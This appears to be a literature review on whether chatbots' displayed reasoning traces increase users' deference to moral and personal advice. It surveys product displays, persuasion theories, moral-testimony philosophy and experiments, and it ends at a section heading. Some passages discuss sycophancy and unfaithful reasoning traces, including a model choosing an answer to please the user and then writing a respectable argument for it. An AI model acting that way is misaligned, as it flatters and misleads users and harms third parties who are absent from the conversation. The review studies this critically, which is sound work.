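# Does showing an AI's reasoning make people defer more to its moral and interpersonal advice?

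## What is shown, and what counts as deference

Many AI chatbots write out reasoning before they answer, and several show users that reasoning or a shortened version of it. Developers introduced the technique for mathematics, programming and other work with many steps, but people also ask these chatbots whether to report a colleague, how to split an inheritance, or who was in the wrong in an argument. The question is whether people follow such advice more readily when they see the reasoning than when they get the same advice without it. This matters most when the advice favours the user at someone else's expense, because the other person is usually not in the conversation.

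In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had language models play economic games and found that models with built-in reasoning cooperated less than their counterparts without it. In a closing discussion of ethics, they raised the concern that users may defer to recommendations from such models that "appear rational" and use them to justify not cooperating. They added that people place more trust in AI systems they regard as capable reasoners. They did not test their concern about deference on human readers, and the players in their games were all models.

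The concern also involves two possible effects that can occur separately. A reasoning model might give more selfish advice, and visible reasoning might make any advice more convincing. If a company runs the reasoning but hides it, only the first effect is possible. A test of the second has to keep the advice the same and change only what the reader sees.

### Four kinds of text

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each depending on those before it. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, and then generates its answer with the trace as part of its input. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, a trace typically contains a restatement of the question, attempts at a solution, checks on intermediate results, and approaches the model abandons when they fail. The trace is ordinary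 text, and it isn't guaranteed to report what produced the answer. The degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

A user who sees the raw trace sees all of this, including the false starts. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) points out that such text naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, and that it is meant to improve the model's performance, not to persuade anyone.

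A summary of the trace differs from the trace itself because a person or another model has selected what to keep. Hesitations that might have put a reader on guard are an obvious thing to cut, and without them the summary would look more settled than the trace.

Some chatbots show a short statement of intentions instead. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that displayed such statements for five seconds before it replied. When one participant felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents, the chatbot displayed "thinking" that said it aimed to provide expert guidance based on psychological studies, then suggested setting aside regular time each week for calls or visits. The statement contains no reasoning that leads to this suggestion. Cox and colleagues used the same prompting to generate suggestions with and without a statement,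 so any difference in how people received them came from the framing.

A justification gives reasons for the answer, either within it or after it, as in "apologise first, because you were the one who raised your voice." Chatbots offer justifications whether or not they show a trace, so readers in an experiment that hides the trace may still see some reasons, and the experiment is often comparing fewer reasons with more.

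"Displayed reasoning" means any text, raw or summarised, that an interface presents as the model's thinking before it answers. A statement of intentions counts if it appears in a thinking pane, as in Cox's study, but it is a poor substitute for a reasoning trace because it contains no steps that a reader could check.

### What the main products display

In the Claude app, users can expand a "Thinking" section above the answer to read a summary of the model's thinking, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, users cannot turn thinking off. Anthropic says the summary is useful for "verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion", which seems optimistic because the summary condenses a text that may not itself faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic tells developers that a different model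 writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw trace. Companies that build their own products on the newer Claude models get no thinking text unless they request it. In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking, but Anthropic moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

What ChatGPT shows depends on the plan and the setting. Paying users choose a thinking level, from Instant upwards, while free users get fast answers and a Think option for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In a slightly earlier version of that page, OpenAI noted that Instant on its Plus and Pro plans does not move up to a higher level for a complex request, even if the user asks it to think harder. OpenAI's plainest account of the display itself is in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which covers the previous generation of models. Users who selected Thinking by hand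 always saw a "Thinking trace", but those whose question ChatGPT had routed to Thinking automatically might not see one if the reasoning was brief. The same models sometimes opened with a short preamble on what they planned to do, similar to the statements Cox and colleagues studied. Someone who types a quick question about a quarrel at the Instant level therefore probably gets an answer and no trace.

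OpenAI does not give developers the raw text either. It describes the reasoning as opaque items that the model can reuse across turns but outsiders cannot read. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has also been able to begin answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). A reader may therefore absorb part of the advice before the model has finished the reasoning behind it.

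Google's documentation covers software built on its Gemini models, not the Gemini app. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers receive only the final output by default but can switch on "thought summaries", which Google defines as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts. Chen and colleagues described the ChatGPT and Gemini consumer apps in 2025 as showing abbreviated paragraphs of reasoning.

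DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was the most open. In early 2025, its R1 model showed users its thought process, and OpenAI then revealed more of its o3-mini model's reasoning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. DeepSeek's display may have changed since, but anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 on their own machine can still read the whole trace.

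So most users of the big closed products see a summary of the reasoning, and in Claude's case it stays hidden until they click. Experiments tend to make the reasoning harder to skip. Chen and colleagues produced a streamlined version of Gemini's raw reasoning and displayed it word by word to make sure participants read it. This design measures the effect of reading the text. Offering the same text in a product would probably have a smaller effect, because some users never open it.

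### Measuring deference

To defer is to move one's judgement or action towards advice because the adviser gave it. That cause is hard to establish, and the three usual measures vary in how well they capture it.

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. It is easy to collect, but it includes decisions people would have made without the advice. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants screened job candidates with an AI's help. Those who saw none of its reasoning but had the same information as the AI agreed with it in 88.7% of decisions. Much of that agreement is presumably because the participant and the AI reached the same view from the same CV.

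The switching rate is the share of people who agree with the advice after seeing it, among those who disagreed at first. Measuring it requires an answer both before and after the advice. Suppose 100 people consider whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, 60 favour telling, and the chatbot also favours telling. If 75 favour telling afterwards and none of the original 60 has changed their mind, the agreement rate is 75%. The switching rate is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, which is a much better guide to the effect of the advice.

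For judgements on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

For example, a user puts 30% of the blame for a quarrel on their partner. The chatbot puts the partner's share at 70%, and the user then changes their estimate to 50%. The weight is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5, so the user moved halfway to the chatbot's figure. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

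The formula is undefined when the user already agrees with the advice, and erratic when the two start close together. For example, a user who begins at 68%, reads 70% and ends at 75% scores 3.5. Averages are also ambiguous, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt it fully and the other half don't move. Those two groups would behave quite differently when a decision can't be split, such as whether to move out.

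Asking for an initial judgement may also change the result. Designers use "cognitive forcing" to reduce careless agreement, adding an interface step that makes users think first, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's. Experiments that measure switching or the weight of advice include such a step for every participant. Chen and colleagues required an independent first decision partly to rule out the possibility that participants were using the AI as a shortcut. People using a chatbot at home mostly skip this step, so these experiments could understate how much people defer in everyday use.

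Whichever measure is used, isolating the effect of displayed reasoning requires two groups that receive the same advice, one with the reasoning and one without. The effect is the difference between the two groups' weights (or rates). Chen and colleagues showed their comparison group a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", so that all participants knew the system reasoned but only some could read its reasoning. Turning a model's thinking on for one group and off for the other would not isolate the effect, because the advice itself might change.

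### Deference when no answer is correct

Deferring is often sensible. For example, a person who knows they are angry has good reason to give weight to a calmer view. The problem is unwarranted deference, which does not depend on how good the advice or its reasons are.

Over-reliance, which is close to this, is simple to test on factual questions. It means following AI advice when it is wrong, on a question with a checkable answer. Chen and colleagues could count errors because they had generated the correct hiring decisions themselves, from a formula that combined three ratings of each candidate. No formula gives the partner's true share of the blame. The user who moved from 30% to 50% may have been talked out of a fair view, or may have been blaming themselves too much. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. Researchers can instead examine how the person came to change their estimate,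 and there are four workable signs.

Reversing the advice is the most direct check for deference. All participants read the same account of a quarrel, but half are told that the partner bears 70% of the blame and half are told 10%, each with its own reasoning. If people who start at 30% move halfway toward the advice (a weight of 0.5), one group ends at 50% and the other at 20%. Some movement in either direction is reasonable for anyone who considers the chatbot a fair judge. But if both groups give the advice equal weight, that suggests the advice, rather than the facts of the quarrel, determined which way they moved.

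A researcher can also keep the advice the same and vary the quality of the reasons. One group reads a sound argument, and another reads one that is circular or misstates what the user wrote. If both groups shift equally far toward the advice, they are responding to the presence of reasoning rather than its content. This sign of deference is the most relevant to displayed reasoning, since a long trace could impress a reader who has barely followed it. The test requires agreement about which reasons are bad, which is fairly easy to reach for obvious errors but difficult for contested moral principles.

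Another sign of deference is that people set aside facts only they know. In the second half of Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants also received a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which represented what an interviewer learns in person. This rating counted for more than either of the other two, and the experimenters told participants that the AI did not have it. Participants then relied on the AI less, but those who could see its reasoning reduced their reliance by a smaller amount. The equivalent in a quarrel might be a user who knows that their partner had been up all night with a sick child, never tells the chatbot, and still accepts its harsh verdict on the partner's temper. We can see the problem without knowing the right verdict, because the fact matters and the chatbot lacked it.

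The last sign of deference is that users drop their agreement with the chatbot after hearing the other side. A chatbot that advises on a quarrel normally has only one party's account. An experimenter can let the user settle on a view, then show them the other person's version and ask again. Users who change their minds at that point had accepted a verdict that one side's account could not support. Alone, this is the weakest of the four signs, because reasonable people revise their views when they learn something new. It is more informative when users who read the reasoning are compared with those who did not. If the first group were surer of the verdict beforehand and then abandoned it more often, the reasoning had given them confidence that the evidence did not justify.

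### Whose interest the advice serves

Self-interested advice tells users to serve their own interest at other people's expense. In one of the games in Li and Shirado, for example, four players hold 100 points each and choose whether to put them into a common pool, which the game doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes, everyone finishes with 200. If one player keeps their points while the other three contribute, that player finishes with 250 and the others with 150 each. Keeping the points always leaves a player 50 points better off than contributing, whatever the others do. Advice to keep them is therefore arithmetically correct in a single round, and a reasoning trace could set out every step without an error. But if all four players follow that advice, each finishes with 100 instead of the 200 they would have had if everyone had contributed.

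Conflicted advice serves the adviser or the company behind it. Suppose a user asks how to make peace with a sister, and the chatbot recommends an expensive gift from a shop that pays the chatbot's owner a commission. This example is invented, but ChatGPT does carry product listings, and in October 2026 OpenAI added a button for trying on clothes virtually. The user loses from conflicted advice and so has a motive to be suspicious of it. Users have no such motive to resist self-interested advice, because they stand to gain from what it recommends. Evidence that people see through a sales pitch is therefore only weak evidence that they would question advice to keep their points.

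Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case supports. It partly overlaps with self-interested advice. Raising the partner's share of the blame from 30% to 70% could be both. But a model can flatter a user about their poetry without disadvantaging anyone else, and it can recommend a selfish course of action in a cold tone.

The measures also miss people who use self-interested advice to justify what they already wanted to do. Li and Shirado worried that people would use rational-looking advice to justify not cooperating, and some of those people will have wanted to keep their points from the start. The advice matches their initial answer and they don't change it, so their switching rate is zero and their weight of advice is undefined. The advice may still have affected them by giving them a reason to offer the other three players.

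## Theories of why visible reasons would raise or lower deference

Most theories of how reasons persuade people predate chatbots. Social psychologists tested the best-known ones in the 1970s and 1980s with printed messages, interview transcripts and requests to use a photocopier. The theories differ on what people do with an argument, so they also differ on how seeing a chatbot's reasoning would affect whether someone takes its advice.

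### Reasons that people barely read

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people test the arguments against what they already know. On the peripheral route, they skip that work and respond to a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. People take the central route only when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the question through. One example is an advertisement that lists 20 reasons to prefer a brand of cigarettes. An older smoker might study the claims about tar, while a teenager who doesn't smoke might briefly warm to the brand because the list is long.

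A reasoning trace could work as a cue in the same way. Petty and Cacioppo hold that views formed by the peripheral route fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and predict behaviour less well. If the look of a trace persuades a user, that user should abandon the chatbot's verdict fairly readily after hearing the other side of the quarrel.

But under the theory, a feature of a message can also act as an argument itself, or change how hard and how fairly people think. A trace could do any of these, so almost any difference between people who see one and people who don't would fit the theory. Varying the quality of the arguments gives a sharper test. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) did this with undergraduates and found that argument quality mattered most to students for whom the issue was personally relevant. The others responded mainly to the speaker's expertise. If that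 result applies here, people who ask about their own quarrels should read the reasoning carefully, though perhaps not fairly. Petty and Cacioppo expect thinking to become biased when a possible answer is threatening, as when parents must decide whether their children are delinquents.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain the shortcuts as learned rules of thumb, one of which is "argument length equals argument strength". In their account, people compare how confident they are with how confident they want to be. If a rule of thumb makes them confident enough, they stop there; otherwise they study the content, provided they have the time and knowledge. A long reasoning trace might make people confident enough by its length alone, which would remove their motive to read it.

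The effect of length is hard to test because longer messages usually contain more arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people either two arguments or six. The larger number had more effect on those who expected to discuss the topic later, who were presumably reading for content. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, separated length from content. Their 120 students read an interview in which a biology student gave three arguments against preserving the environment. Each argument ran to about 160 words in the long version and about 80 in the short one, with essentially the same information.

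The students rated their views on a 15-point scale, where a higher score meant less support for preservation. Among those who could list few facts or experiences on the topic, the long messages produced average scores of 4.92 with strong arguments and 5.86 with weak ones, compared with 3.59 and 4.21 for the short messages. The padded version of the weak arguments therefore persuaded these students most. Among the students who could list the most, length made almost no difference, and strong arguments produced scores about a point higher than weak ones. The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, since each came from only 8 to 14 students and the overall test of whether length mattered more to the less knowledgeable was not statistically significant.

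The extreme version of this idea, that a reason needs no content at all, comes from a photocopier experiment. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". When the asker had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the asker had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that a request followed by any reason sets off a habit of agreeing, and that people start to attend to the content when agreeing inconveniences them more.

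The result became famous on very little data. Gelman, a statistician, notes in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The 33-point gain from an empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. The theory depends on the difference between that gain and the zero gain for large favours, which has a standard error of 19 points. In Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they had evidently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one popular books have taken from the study.

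Even taken at face value, the copier experiment gives little support to the idea that empty reasoning would sway someone over a serious moral choice, because the empty reason did not increase compliance when the favour was large. The result would apply better to small matters, such as whether to skip a colleague's leaving drinks. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), and reported that empty explanations from a nutrition recommender might earn about as much trust as real ones. The study had 30 participants in three groups, too few to establish that the two kinds of explanation work equally well.

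### Ease, effort and signs of a mind

How easy a trace is to read may also affect deference. Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency", and a long-standing hypothesis is that people mistake it for a sign of truth, so a smoothly worded claim seems more likely to be right. Chatbots write smoothly even when they are wrong, so fluency would be a poor guide to whether their advice is right. If the hypothesis is correct, a tidy summary should produce more deference than a raw trace, and a trace full of abandoned attempts might produce less than showing no trace.

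Visible effort would instead raise deference. People who can't judge the quality of a piece of work often go by how much labour seems to have gone into it. A trace that runs for a minute, abandons one approach and checks a detail looks careful, and the abandoned attempt adds to that impression. But Chen and colleagues showed their comparison group a spinner, which also suggests effort, so their experiment would have missed any part of the effect that comes from merely knowing that the AI has worked on the problem.

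Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, suggest that giving reasons makes an AI seem more human, because people associate reasoning with human minds. They connect this with older research in which people applied social rules to computers. If a chatbot seems to reason like a person, disagreeing with it may feel uncomfortable, as disagreeing with a person does. Any text that looks like thinking should then have some effect on deference, including the brief statements of intention that Cox and colleagues displayed.

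Venerina and colleagues proposed two other explanations. Reasons give people information to weigh against their own moral views, and reasons make the AI look transparent. Their experiment only compared answers with and without reasons, so it could not distinguish between the three explanations. They also said that reasons could backfire by reminding people that the advice comes from an algorithm, particularly on questions that seem to call for empathy.

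### An excuse for what one already wanted

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) apply this to chatbots in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, proposing that some users follow the advice first and then decide that it was plausible.

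A user could also have reached a conclusion before opening the chatbot. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday is offered a concert ticket. They want to go, but they also want to keep seeing themselves as a reliable friend. Research on self-serving justifications finds that people take more for themselves when they can find a reason that leaves their self-image intact. A reasoning trace that mentions burnout, the friend's other options and the value of rare experiences gives them a better reason than they would have dared to write themselves, and it appears to come from a disinterested party.

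Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the same selectivity in how people use rules of thumb. People who want to defend a position may apply "experts know best" when an expert agrees with them and find a reason to distrust the expert when they disagree. The user with the concert ticket might consider a long trace thorough if it recommends the concert and long-winded if it recommends the removal van.

This account bears most directly on advice that serves the user's own interests. It predicts that reasons will increase deference when the advice suits the user and do little when it doesn't. The quality of the reasons should hardly matter as long as they look respectable. The effect may also appear in what people do, or in how guilty they feel about it, but not in the judgements they state.

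Selfish advice also complicates experiments on argument quality. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, object that Petty and Cacioppo did not distinguish how desirable an argument makes an outcome look from how probable it makes that outcome look. Readers might rate an argument for going to the concert as strong because they want to go. An experimenter comparing good and bad reasons for selfish advice therefore has to keep the outcome equally attractive in both.

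### How reasons could lower deference

Visible reasons may lower deference because they give people something to reject, whereas someone who receives advice without reasons can judge only the adviser. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people are lax about their own arguments but fairly demanding about other people's, especially when they dislike the conclusion. They think reasoning serves partly to protect listeners from bad arguments, since speakers often have an interest in persuading them.

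Visible reasoning can make people less willing to follow advice if they object to its values or notice errors in it. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to move their father into a care home, and its reasoning is mainly about how much of the inheritance a live-in carer would use up. The person might have accepted the recommendation alone but reject it after reading the reasoning. Weak explanations can also make people trust an AI less than it deserves. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that weak explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy in an image-classification task.

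If people are vigilant in this way, displayed reasoning should reduce deference to badly argued advice and may increase deference to well-argued advice. Vigilance protects people less well against advice that favors their own interests, because they examine arguments for what they want to hear less closely, and because the argument may contain no error to find, as with the argument for keeping one's points in Li and Shirado's game.

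Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who study how people work with AI, treat checking as a matter of cost and benefit. People follow advice unchecked when checking is more trouble than it is worth, so reasons reduce over-reliance only if they make checking cheaper. In a simple version, a user who expects a check to catch any error will make one when

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × loss from following wrong advice

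Suppose a user thinks there is a one in ten chance that the advice is bad, and expects bad advice to cause an hour of trouble. Checking the advice is then worth up to six minutes of the user's time. If checking would take ten minutes without any reasons shown, the user accepts the advice unchecked. A short, clear argument that cuts the time to four minutes makes checking worthwhile, but a rambling trace that takes fifteen minutes to follow does not.

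The same calculation gives worse results for other people. When selfish advice is wrong, most of the loss falls on someone else. If the user stands to lose only ten minutes, a check is worth only one minute of their time, and they won't read even the short argument. In a quarrel, the most useful check is often to ask the other person what happened, and a trace doesn't make that conversation easier.

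### Advice as relief

Krügel and colleagues found that advice on a moral dilemma moved people about equally with and without an argument attached. They explain this by the distress of having to choose when every option is bad. Advice ends that distress, so people take it either way, then justify taking it by pointing to the adviser's authority or the plausibility of the advice. On this account, reasons would change how people describe their decision but not the decision itself.

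Relief is a plausible explanation for the results, though Krügel and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of answers. It also fits some problems better than others. People may welcome any answer when they have no preference between two bad outcomes for strangers, but someone who has been furious with their sister for a week probably wants a particular answer, and advice to apologise would bring them no relief.

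An average effect of zero could also mean that the mechanisms cancel out. If a reasoning trace impresses half its readers and puts off the other half, the group that saw it will agree with the advice about as often as the group that didn't. Experimenters can look for this by varying the quality of the reasons, or by analyzing readers whom the advice suits separately from the rest.

### Moral testimony and moral understanding

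Philosophers also ask whether anything is wrong with deference when the adviser is right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, starts with someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. It seems fine for them to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but odder to take the friend's word that eating animals is wrong and inquire no further. Hills calls a moral claim made without reasons "pure moral testimony".

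Sarah McGrath treats the oddity of moral deference as something philosophers need to explain. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* holds that moral deference has a problem that ordinary deference does not. This is especially awkward for people who believe in objective moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains that if such facts exist, an expert should be able to report them like any others.

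Hills's own answer is that the person who defers may gain knowledge but misses moral understanding, which consists of grasping why a moral claim is true. She describes this grasp as a set of six abilities. People who understand can:

- follow someone else's explanation of the claim;
- explain it in their own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reason;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, from a similar reason;
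- supply the reason when given the conclusion;
- supply the right reason for a similar conclusion.

These abilities take practice, as riding a bicycle does, and people do not usually gain them by hearing the answer. Hills also thinks understanding affects the worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right has acted rightly, but has not responded to the reasons that make it right.

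Other philosophers defend deference, or at least find less wrong with it. Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She thinks that when women tell him certain men are sexist, he should believe them even if he cannot see their reasons. Paulina Sliwa suggests that the standard examples mislead us. In one of her examples, Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit and phones a friend to ask what to do. She thinks we are troubled that Sam needed to ask, but that he did well to find out, since he didn't know. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring a reliable adviser does not by itself produce understanding. Hills concedes that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it.

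A chatbot that shows its reasoning is not giving pure moral testimony, and Hills does not object to advice that people assess critically. Boyd goes further in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, arguing that testimony can itself be a source of understanding. In what Boyd calls cooperative testimony, listeners' own background beliefs play a significant part in their accepting what they hear. On both views, displayed reasoning is in principle better than a bare verdict, provided that readers think it through.

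Understanding a chatbot's reason takes more work than accepting it. Suppose the chatbot advises a user to keep a promise to help a friend move because the friend turned down other help on account of it. A user who understands this reason can see that the obligation would weaken if two of the friend's cousins had since offered to carry boxes. They can also see that a similar obligation arises when a colleague swaps a shift because of something they said. A user who has deferred to the chatbot on the reason as well as the conclusion can repeat the reason, and may seem to understand it, but won't know how the obligation changes when the facts do.

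If going to the concert is wrong, a persuasive case for going can also leave the user with only the feeling of understanding, because on Hills's definition nobody can understand why a false claim is true. An unfaithful trace, which misreports how the model reached its answer, can still state the consideration that makes the answer right, and a reader can learn from that. Readers who don't test the reasons are at greater risk of being misled, because a model that chose its answer to please the user can still write a respectable argument for it.

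Some understanding may not come from text. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills's list of abilities as too narrow, partly because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone whose friends have failed to turn up on moving day may know something about the promise that they couldn't learn from reading a trace.

### What the accounts predict

The table shows how the effect of displayed reasoning should vary under each mechanism. Many entries are extrapolations, since most of the theories were not written about chatbots. Two comparisons look especially useful. Padding a trace without adding arguments should increase deference if people judge it by length or effort, but reduce deference if they judge it by ease of reading. False starts should increase deference if people admire effort, but reduce it if they read vigilantly.

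Cognitive forcing requires users to form a view first, which should weaken the cues because it brings their own knowledge to mind. Wood and colleagues found that the students with the most knowledge to draw on were hard to sway with padding. Forming a view first may do less against excuses, since the user's first view may be the selfish one.

| Mechanism | Quality of reasons | Length | Visible doubt | Own view formed first | Advice suits the user |
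|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons as a cue | Matters little | Longer text raises deference | Mixed: adds length but looks less sure | Weakens the effect | Stronger effect, if people pick the rule that suits them |
| Ease of reading | Matters little | Long or dense text lowers deference | Lowers deference | Weakens the effect | Matters little |
| Visible effort | Matters little | Longer text raises deference | False starts raise deference | Probably weakens the effect | Matters little |
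| Sign of a mind | Matters little | Matters little once the text looks like thinking | May raise deference by seeming human | Unclear | Matters little |
| Excuse | Reasons need only look respectable | Matters little | Weakens the excuse | Little help if the first view is selfish | Effect appears mainly when it does |
| Vigilance | Bad reasons lower deference; good ones may raise it | More text gives more to object to | Lowers deference by showing weak points | Sharpens scrutiny | Weaker scrutiny |
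| Cheaper checking | Matters if the reader can check the reasons | Long text makes checking dearer | Helps by showing where to check | Helps by giving a comparison | Less checking if others bear the loss |
| Relief | No effect | No effect | Matters only if the advice itself becomes vague | Less need for advice, with or without reasons | Matters little in a true dilemma |

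## Experiments on moral and personal advice with and without visible reasoning

Few researchers have given people the same moral or personal advice with and without reasons, and those who have report conflicting results. Krügel and colleagues found that adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice did not make it more influential. Venerina and colleagues found that a sentence or two of ethical reasoning made an AI voice much more influential. Cox and colleagues used the setup closest to what a chatbot user sees, but they measured what people thought of the chatbot, not how many took its advice. Work from 2026 mostly supports Krügel and colleagues' result, at least for short written arguments.

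### Advice that works without an argument

Krügel and colleagues presented the footbridge dilemma to 1,269 people in May 2023. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Before judging the push, each participant read advice for or against it. The advice either included an argument or only gave a recommendation, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. This made eight groups of about 160 people each.

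Among the 647 people who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, those who read an argument were no easier to sway. With an argument, 70% approved of pushing when ChatGPT advised it and 27% when ChatGPT advised against it. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The gap between the two percentages in each pair measures how far the advice moved people:

effect of the argument = (70 − 27) − (77 − 23) = 43 − 54 = −11 points

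The advice appeared to have less effect when it came with an argument, but chance could produce a difference of this size. Of the 647 people, 332 read an argument and 315 did not, while 346 read advice to push and 301 read advice not to. If those two splits were independent, the four groups had between about 147 and 178 people each. The squared standard error of a proportion p in a group of n people is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of the sum of the four squared errors gives a standard error of 6.9 points for the difference, and a 95% interval of roughly −24.5 to +2.5 points.

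Bare advice moved people by 54 points. The top of that interval makes the data hard to reconcile with an argument adding more than about 2.5 points, but they are quite compatible with an argument subtracting 10 or 20. So the experiment is fairly strong evidence against a large boost from reasons, for this dilemma and this kind of argument, but it provides little evidence about whether reasons put some people off.

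According to the published version, *Justification optional* (2026), which describes the experiment as preregistered, giving reasons did not make people accept advice more readily from a human moral adviser either. This counts against any explanation that depends on how people see machines, so the researchers turned to the idea that advice relieves people of a painful choice.

There are two reasons for caution. First, nobody gave a judgement before reading the advice, so opposite reactions to the argument could have cancelled out without being detected. Second, the dilemma itself contains the main argument for each side. Anyone who reads that five people will die unless someone kills one can guess why an adviser would recommend or forbid the push, so a written argument adds little. Someone asking about their own family might learn more from the adviser's reasons.

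Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, made a similar comparison with more ordinary problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. The 663 participants, all in the UK, first used a slider to mark what the seller should do, from the selfish option (scored −50) to the altruistic one (scored 50). They then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, their own questions and got sensible answers. Finally, they saw the dilemma again, along with four sentences from AdviceAI in favour of the selfish option.

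Those four sentences came in three versions. The first gave relevant reasons: the extra $100 could pay for an upgrade or a course, and the uncle would probably understand. The second recommended the online sale and then repeated the facts to match the first in length. The third gave absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel undervalued at $200. Matching the lengths matters because some theories predict that people respond to the amount of text, and in most experiments the version with reasons is also longer.

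Landes and colleagues detected no difference between people who read relevant reasons and people who read none. Across these groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, a shift of 8.4 points towards selfishness. People who read no reasons shifted 6.9 points in that direction, while those who read absurd reasons shifted 6.9 points towards altruism.

The reported "no difference" is compatible with a modest benefit from reasons. If the two groups together moved 8.4 points and the group without reasons moved 6.9, the group with relevant reasons must have moved about 9.9, which is 3 points more. The reported test statistics imply a standard error of about 2.1 for this gap, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +7. At the upper end, relevant reasons would have doubled the effect of the advice. This experiment therefore excludes less than the footbridge one does, relative to how far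 advice without reasons moved people.

The relevant reasons may also have been rather poor. Landes and colleagues had used the same passages in an earlier experiment with 189 people, who rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. A better case for selling to the stranger might have swayed more people. Still, these are the kind of reasons a mainstream chatbot gave when asked. Participants who read them were more likely to say that the advice had good reasons behind it and that those reasons had made them rethink, but their views did not shift detectably further.

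Landes and colleagues conclude that people apply a test of "seems good enough": they accept the recommendation unless something in the text looks plainly wrong. The result for the absurd version fits this, since its readers did notice the content, but a sentient laptop is easy to reject without much thought. A much better test of whether people check the reasoning would be a trace that misstates what the user said, or that changes "your uncle might not mind" to "your uncle won't mind". The experiment didn't include errors of this kind.

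The adviser's reputation had surprisingly little effect. In another of their experiments, with 490 people, half the participants first used a version of AdviceAI that gave useless answers. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After two questions, participants rated this chatbot 71 points lower than the useful one on a 100-point scale. But when it later gave a normal four-sentence answer about the laptop or a used car, that answer swayed people about as much as the same answer from the useful chatbot.

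In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff similarly found that AI advice was as persuasive as human advice across twenty everyday dilemmas. Both altruistic and selfish advice shifted decisions. Wolff interprets these results to mean that people use advice as a rule of thumb.

An older experiment provides weak evidence that a statement from an "AI" can influence moral choices even without visible reasoning. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a donor kidney. Some participants first read that an AI had analysed their answers and found that they cared more about life expectancy than about how many children a patient supports. This feedback was random and came with no reasons. These participants chose the patient with the longer life expectancy in 56% of cases on average, compared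 with 45% for people who got no feedback. But the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, the opposite feedback had no reliable effect, and an earlier version with 91 people found no effect.

### A staged voice that gained from giving reasons

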